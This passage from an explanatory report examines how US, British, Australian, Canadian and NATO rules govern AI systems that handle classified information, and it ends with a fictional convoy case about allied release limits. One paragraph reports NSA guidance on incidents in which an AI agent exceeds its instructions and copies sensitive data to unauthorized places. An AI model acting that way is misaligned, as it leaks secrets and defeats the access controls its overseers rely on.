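Whether NSPM-11 also canceled the directive is less clear. The whole of ICD 505 could be called "associated guidance", because it was meant to advance the goals of NSM-25 and its rules on impact assessments and risk management refer to that memorandum and its companion framework. But Haines issued it under other authorities, including the National Security Act and a 2022 law (now 50 U.S.C. 3334m) that requires the director of national intelligence to set AI policies for the agencies. Section D.7 depends on the classification system rather than on NSM-25. NSPM-11 also directs intelligence agencies to update their policies after new guidance appears, which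 would make little sense if all those policies had already lapsed.

The better reading is that D.7 remains in force until ODNI changes it, but that the provisions that depend on NSM-25 need replacing. ODNI doesn't appear to have announced a successor, but one may be coming. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* reported in March 2026 that ODNI was preparing a policy framework and standards for AI in cybersecurity and other tools, and was aligning its systems and policies with the Pentagon's.

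The agencies also have interim guidance on acquiring and using foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most AI assistants. No public version appears to specify which secrets a model may receive.

### The missing follow-up documents

The White House ordered several documents that could change how these rules work. The Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computers, were to produce a governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, by about September 3. A classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" was due at the same time. Guidance setting baseline security practices for AI was due by about October 3.

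As of early December 2026, the governance policy doesn't appear to be public. There is no clear public confirmation that the annex exists, although officials could have issued it on time without announcing it. The status of the security baseline is also unclear. Four senior officials must review it before publication, so the agencies could have met their deadline without publishing it.

This delay also affects agencies' own AI policies, which they must revise after the new guidance comes out and then review every year. An agency waiting for the governance policy may keep using rules written to fit a memorandum that no longer exists.

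### NSPM-12 and the separation of classification levels

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), signed a week after NSPM-11, covers the security of national security systems. These include computers used to handle intelligence, command military forces or process classified information. It barely mentions AI, but it determines who may approve the barriers that an AI system would need to serve people with different clearances.

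NSPM-12 re-establishes the Committee on National Security Systems, requires agencies to comply with its directives, and makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the National Manager for national security systems. Through the committee, the National Manager sets requirements for separating classification levels, "whether between systems or on the same system". An assistant that answers both Secret and Top Secret users from one installation needs separation on the same system.

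The National Manager's requirements also cover cross-domain solutions, which are controlled gateways between networks at different classification levels. The NSA must test these products before approving them. An agency would need such a gateway to send re-marked answers from the TOP SECRET//SI/TK model to a Secret network. The National Manager may issue emergency directives when a threat is serious enough, and could use one to make an agency disconnect an AI system that was leaking information.

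The committee had until about September 10 to review all its policies, then another 90 days to withdraw or revise those it had identified, which would end around December 9 if the review took the full time. It also had to report by September 10 on cloud services for civilian agencies at levels up to Top Secret special access programs, in coordination with the computing plan ordered in NSPM-11. Any resulting rules might not be public, because the committee will publish its guidance on Secret and Top Secret networks as well as unclassified ones.

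### Pentagon rules

The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Hegseth issued in January 2026, favors wider access to data. It requires the military services to catalog their data at every classification level. It also lets the department's chief digital and AI officer direct the release of data to cleared users with a valid purpose, subject to security rules. An office that refuses a request from that officer must justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering within seven days.

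The strategy doesn't abolish need-to-know, since a cleared user with a valid purpose is close to someone with a clearance and a need for the information. It does put more pressure on offices that withhold too much, a problem the 9/11 Commission traced partly to the lack of any penalty for doing so. But a valid purpose belongs to a particular user. If the officer requests patrol schedules for a shared AI library, one planner's purpose doesn't justify giving them to everyone who uses the library. The office that owns the schedules could offer a range, or access within an enclave, instead of refusing outright.

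GenAI.mil has a simpler limit. Because the system has a Level 5 rating, users are not allowed to enter classified data. They can normally recognize such data by its markings, but they might not recognize a classified compilation, such as a summary that combines the three unclassified records about the engineers' move north.

A newer instruction comes closer to naming the information staff must withhold. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that chief information officer Kirsten Davies signed it on August 31 and that it took effect on September 8. Staff may not enter nonpublic code, configuration scripts, infrastructure definitions, schematics or documentation into generative AI services outside the department's systems or without its approval. The restriction depends on the service, so staff may give the same code to an approved assistant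 on a Pentagon network.

For approved services that work on the department's own software, officials want contracts to guarantee that suppliers won't use government data or users' prompts to train public or "DoW-external models". That wording doesn't rule out training a model for use inside the department. The instruction also requires software teams to record which models, versions and significant data sets they used. If a secret later turned up in code, investigators could use those records to look for its source.

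### NSA security guidance

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with other US agencies and with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends encryption, access controls and a tamper-resistant record of where data came from and how it moved through an AI system. Such a record would help intelligence agencies meet ICD 505's traceability requirement.

The same document advises that, in general, an AI system's output should have the same classification as its input data. For a retrieval system, this usually leads to the same marking as ICD 505. For a fine-tuned model, the marking depends on what counts as input. If a user puts an unclassified question to the model trained on SI and TK reports, the answer could be unclassified if only the question counts, or TOP SECRET//SI/TK if the training data counts too. Intelligence agencies have to follow ICD 505 in such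 a case, because the NSA document is only advice.

Advice on agents is more restrictive. On April 30, 2026, the NSA (2026) announced that it had joined the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies in issuing *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance on AI systems that carry out tasks. The guidance acknowledges that agents already support important work in defense, but it recommends that organizations never give them "broad or unrestricted access", particularly to sensitive data, and use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It words this limit on tasks more firmly than Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, which presented the limit as an ideal.

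Taken literally, that advice would keep agents out of all classified work, but the Pentagon's January strategy includes projects that use agents for planning and battle management. Neither document resolves the conflict. The Committee on National Security Systems could turn the advice into a binding directive under NSPM-12, but it doesn't appear to have done so publicly.

In October the NSA and its partners announced ten practices for preparing for and handling incidents in which an agent exceeds its instructions, with special attention to people who protect national security systems (NSA, 2026). These incidents include agents moving sensitive data to unauthorized systems inside or outside the organization. Internal transfers matter for need-to-know because an agent that copies a sonar report from its compartment to a general supply folder has caused a leak, even though nothing has left the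 navy's network. The guidance came out 17 days after the NSPM-11 security baseline was due, but the announcement doesn't present it as that baseline.

### What no public rule settles

No public US rule appears to list the secrets that officials must keep from every AI system. ICD 505 doesn't bar AI from any category of classified data, and its marking test applies only after a system has been exposed to classified data. The public text of NSPM-11 and NSPM-12 contains no such list, though the classified annex to NSPM-11 might. The Pentagon's limits depend on the network or the service, and the NSA's advice on agents depends on how sensitive the task is.

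Suppose an official is authorized to know a covert source's name and to use an AI system in an enclave approved for that name. ICD 505's public text does not prohibit the official from entering the name into the system, as long as staff mark the outputs correctly. The agency that runs the source may have stricter internal rules, but ICD 505 leaves that decision to the agency.

The public rules also don't settle whose access rights an agent should use. ICD 505 determines how to mark an agent's answer, but doesn't require each request to stay within the rights of both the user and every agent in the chain. The public rules don't specify whether a language model may act as the barrier between classification levels or whether ordinary software must do so, but NSPM-12 gives the NSA authority to decide.

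Current rules also don't settle how to remove information from a trained model. ICD 505 makes each agency responsible for its AI systems until it retires them, but it doesn't cover what to do when a foreign partner withdraws a report that has already changed a model's weights. If the agency tries unlearning, no public standard sets how much of the report the model may still reveal.

If a model derived a genuine detail of nuclear weapon design from published physics papers, that output could be Restricted Data from the moment it appeared, even if the model had never been exposed to a classified document. ICD 505's "reasonable potential" test wouldn't catch it, because the model would have no classified training data to reveal. The directive requires agencies to classify outputs appropriately, but its public text doesn't assign anyone to check for newly created nuclear secrets.

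## How do allied governments and coalitions handle the problem?

The public rules of Britain and Australia mostly limit AI use by the classification of the data and the kind of tool. Like the American rules, they don't appear to list secrets that must be kept from every AI system. That approach works inside one government, but an alliance also has to respect each member's decisions about which other countries may see its reports.

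### British rules

Britain classifies information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, and marks the more sensitive information at the lowest level OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's main AI policy for the armed forces, requires a model developed with classified data to take at least the classification of that data. Staff must also consider whether combining the data calls for a higher classification.

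The British rule is stricter than ICD 505, which lets a US agency decide whether a system could reveal its data. A British model trained on SECRET port reports would be SECRET even if testers could extract nothing from it. But the rule covers the model, not its answers, so it doesn't determine how to mark an answer that gives only the length of a pier.

JSP 936 assigns approval of AI projects by ethical risk, and doesn't appear to set a maximum classification for AI or to mention compartments. One of the ministry's top civil servants, or occasionally a minister, approves critical-risk projects, while individual defense organizations can approve minor-risk ones. The policy calls for a review at least every two years, but no version newer than November 2024 appears to be public. Part 2, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, isn't public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page on military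 AI ethics.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 740 Acceptable Use Policy*, updated in December 2025, bars staff from entering any ministry information into public AI tools. For work, they may use generative AI only if the ministry supplies or authorizes it, and only on equipment that suits the information's classification and any "additional sensitivities and handling requirements". That phrase is broad enough to include compartments, though the policy doesn't name them.

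Civilian departments have had a slightly looser rule. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) let officials put official information into public tools if the government had published it or cleared it for publication. In March 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told Parliament that a website called the AI Knowledge Hub had replaced the Playbook. Her answer didn't include the Hub's limits on classified information.

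Departments also set their own limits. Defra, the environment department, restricts one set of its AI tools to OFFICIAL material, according to its *Information governance*. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* requires a governance board to approve any use of OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or more highly classified data with an AI tool.

The Playbook favored retrieval over training for documents with different permitted readers. It warned that when a model trains on documents with different access controls, there is "currently no way to preserve these controls", although separate adapters are an exception.

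Britain also recognizes the problem of combined data, but its general guidance doesn't automatically raise the classification of a collection. The UK Government's *Guidance 1.1 Working at OFFICIAL* advises that collections of OFFICIAL information may need extra controls. A department could therefore put a large library of documents for an AI system on a better-protected network while leaving the documents at OFFICIAL.

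### Australian rules

Australia has more divisions below SECRET. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are OFFICIAL, OFFICIAL: Sensitive, PROTECTED, SECRET and TOP SECRET.

The Australian Department of Home Affairs' October 2025 advisory, *OFFICIAL Information Use with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, allows agencies to use OFFICIAL information with generative AI. The provider must be OpenAI, Anthropic or a company certified for government hosting, or must have been assessed for foreign ownership, control or influence. Each agency decides which tools to authorize.

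That permission extends to public chatbots, subject to agency policy. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* allows information up to OFFICIAL but forbids anything marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above. An Australian official could therefore paste a routine unpublished memo into ChatGPT if their agency allowed it, while a British defense employee could not.

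Approved tools can handle more sensitive information. Australia's Finance Department uses Microsoft's Copilot on its own network for information up to PROTECTED, according to a copy of the department's statement kept by ANU Cybernetics at the Australian National University. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that under the department's 2026 guidance, which tools staff may use depends on the classification of the data, regardless of the task. The department says a separate government assistant, GovAI Chat, began a trial in April 2026 for up to 5,000 people, but only with OFFICIAL and public information.

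| Government body | Public AI tools | Approved AI tools | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence | No ministry information | The level that suits the equipment | The ministry |
| British civilian departments | Published or cleared information, under the superseded Playbook | Varies, for example OFFICIAL for one set of tools at Defra | Each department |
| Australian agencies | OFFICIAL | Up to PROTECTED in at least one department | Each agency |

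Australia's Department of Home Affairs was also preparing a policy on using PROTECTED information with AI, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs to unleash AI on sensitive government data*. It isn't clear whether the department has finished it. The department's *PSPF Release 2026 now available* (2026), which announces the government's current security rules, lists training on AI use among the changes but doesn't mention a new limit for AI tools.

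Australian rules treat compartments and release limits as "caveats", extra markings added to a classification. The caveats in the Australian Department of Defence's *Guide to Assessing and Protecting Official Information* (2021) include codewords for sensitive compartments, markings from foreign governments, and AUSTEO, which restricts a document to Australian citizens. Another caveat, REL, names the countries that may receive a document.

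A REL marking can restrict AI use by requiring a more secure network than the information's classification does. An older notice, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy amendments*, requires agencies to handle REL information on SECRET or TOP SECRET systems, which enforce release limits, even if the information is only PROTECTED. If that rule still applies, the Finance Department's Copilot can process a PROTECTED report unless it is marked REL.

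### Canada and NATO

Canada's general guide to generative AI, first published in 2023, tells federal staff not to enter sensitive or personal information into tools that the government doesn't manage. Canada's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) recommends how departments should divide responsibility for AI projects. If Canada has published a maximum classification for particular tools, it is more likely to be in its security rules than in a guide like this.

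NATO has four classification levels, from NATO RESTRICTED to COSMIC TOP SECRET. The ATOMAL marking covers nuclear weapons information that the United States or Britain has supplied. Under a 1997 security agreement, members may not pass NATO classified information to anyone outside the alliance without the originator's consent, or use it for purposes unrelated to the North Atlantic Treaty. Because of the second limit, a country that trained an all-purpose national model on NATO reports might break the agreement even if the model never revealed their contents.

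NATO's principles for responsible military AI include lawfulness and reliability. As of late 2024, a NATO board was developing a certification standard based on them, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. Certification could help an ally trust another country's model, but it wouldn't give anyone permission to put a third country's secrets into that model.

### Release limits and consent

When software combines documents, their compartments add up, but the list of countries that may see the result gets shorter. If N₁ to Nₖ are the release lists of the documents behind an answer, the answer may go only to the countries in

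N₁ ∩ N₂ ∩ … ∩ Nₖ.

A report for Australia, Britain and Canada combined with one for Australia and Britain produces an answer for Australia and Britain.

Originator control requires the owner's consent to disclosure, in addition to need-to-know. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Australia arrangements for the handling and transmission of Defence Classified Information* allows disclosure according to need-to-know and "the principle of originator control". If Britain trained a model on Australian reports and wanted to share it with Canada, it would probably need Australia's consent, because the model might reveal those reports.

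Consent is easier to arrange for a document store than for a shared model. The owner of a document can choose which countries read it in a store, but has to accept every country that uses a shared model trained on it. If each owner independently had an 80% chance of agreeing to this, the chance that all of them would agree is about 51% (0.8³) with three owners and 11% (0.8¹⁰) with ten. Engineers can leave out the reports of any country that refuses, but the model then learns less.

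JSP 936 expects allies to share AI components, outputs and data, but its tests are mainly legal and ethical. Before using another country's AI, a senior British official must be satisfied that it meets British policy. Before sharing British AI, the official only "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner's use would be in line with that policy.

The rules on partners' secrets are less visible. The UK Government's *Guidance 1.7* refers officials who hold foreign classified information to an International Classifications Policy, which they must get from the Government Security Group. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether that policy covers AI.

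### A convoy with three allies

Suppose that three fictional allies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are escorting a convoy and share an AI assistant. An officer asks whether the convoy can use a northern strait on Thursday. Two Secret reports bear on the question:

- Alder's shipping report, releasable to all three, shows normal traffic in the strait.
- Birch's intercepted message, releasable only to Alder and Birch, indicates that an enemy has just laid mines there.

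If the officer is from Alder or Birch, the assistant uses both reports, advises against the strait, and marks the answer as releasable to Alder and Birch only. If the officer is from Cedar, the software removes the intercept before the model receives anything. The remaining report shows only normal traffic, so the assistant may recommend the strait, and a Cedar ship may hit a mine even though the filter worked correctly.

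Birch could solve this by approving a tearline for all three allies, such as "Do not use the northern strait before Saturday." The assistant could draft the warning for an officer from Birch, but it couldn't send the warning to Cedar without Birch's consent, because a warning based on the intercept is under the same release limit as the intercept. Someone from Birch would have to be available at any hour, and Cedar might still guess that Birch had a secret source.

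Suppose a Cedar patrol boat also saw a suspicious ship in the strait, and Cedar shared the report only with Alder. An answer that used all three reports could go only to Alder, even though Birch and Cedar had each contributed evidence to it.

### Three ways to share

The allies could run separate national systems, share one system that filters documents by label, or exchange only finished answers.

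| Arrangement | Main gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate national systems | A fault exposes only the reports that one country holds | Allies reach different conclusions without knowing why |
| One shared system with label filtering | Every officer can search everything their country may see | One fault can expose all three countries' reports |
| Finished answers only | The underlying reports stay with their owner | The recipient can't check the evidence |

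With separate systems, Cedar's assistant can't leak the intercept because it never receives it. Birch still has to trust Alder's system, which holds a copy. Separation can also slow a joint operation. In Afghanistan, NATO allies worked for years on separate national networks, until the Afghan Mission Network began connecting them in 2010. Although it was not an AI system, it shows a useful compromise, in which the allies shared a network for information that all of them could see and kept more restricted material elsewhere.

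A shared system with filtering makes better use of reports that only some allies may see, but an administrator from Alder might be able to access reports that Cedar has released only to Birch. Cedar could encrypt its stored files with a key it controls, but the model still has to receive readable text to answer a question. The filter also has to check each user's citizenship, because a Cedar officer on exchange at Alder's headquarters doesn't become entitled to Alder's secrets.

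The allies' labels may not match either. In the British–Australian arrangements, both PROTECTED and OFFICIAL: Sensitive correspond to Britain's OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, so software that converts a British label into an Australian one can't determine which to use. Choosing PROTECTED is safer but could keep routine information out of many tools, so the shared system should store the owner's original marking alongside the converted one. NATO's standard format for machine-readable labels lets systems read each other's markings but doesn't remove differences in meaning.

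Allies reveal the least when they exchange only finished answers, but this can make weak evidence look strong. Alder and Birch might each send Cedar a warning based on the same intercept. If one warning should raise Cedar's estimate of the chance of mines from 10% to 36%, treating the two as independent would raise it to about 74%. Attaching a code number for each source would let Cedar notice the repetition, but it would also reveal that Alder and Birch share a source.

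For most joint operations, combining a shared assistant with national systems is probably best. The shared assistant can hold the reports that every member may see, so it doesn't have to filter them by country. The national systems can keep the rest and send approved warnings to the shared assistant. Warning Cedar about the mines still depends on someone at Birch realizing that Cedar needs to know.

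### NATO's AI systems

NATO already uses AI that raises these questions. In 2025 it bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The purchase announcement described uses such as combining intelligence, choosing targets and planning, but didn't explain how the system would enforce national release limits. NATO may have explained this elsewhere, and much of the design is likely to be classified.

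Later that year, a NATO agency ordered an AI-capable cloud system from Google for a center in Poland where the alliance works with Ukraine. The system is isolated from the internet, which helps keep outsiders out, but isolation doesn't determine which reports each country with access may see. Because Ukraine isn't a NATO member, the 1997 agreement requires the originator's consent before Ukraine receives classified NATO information.
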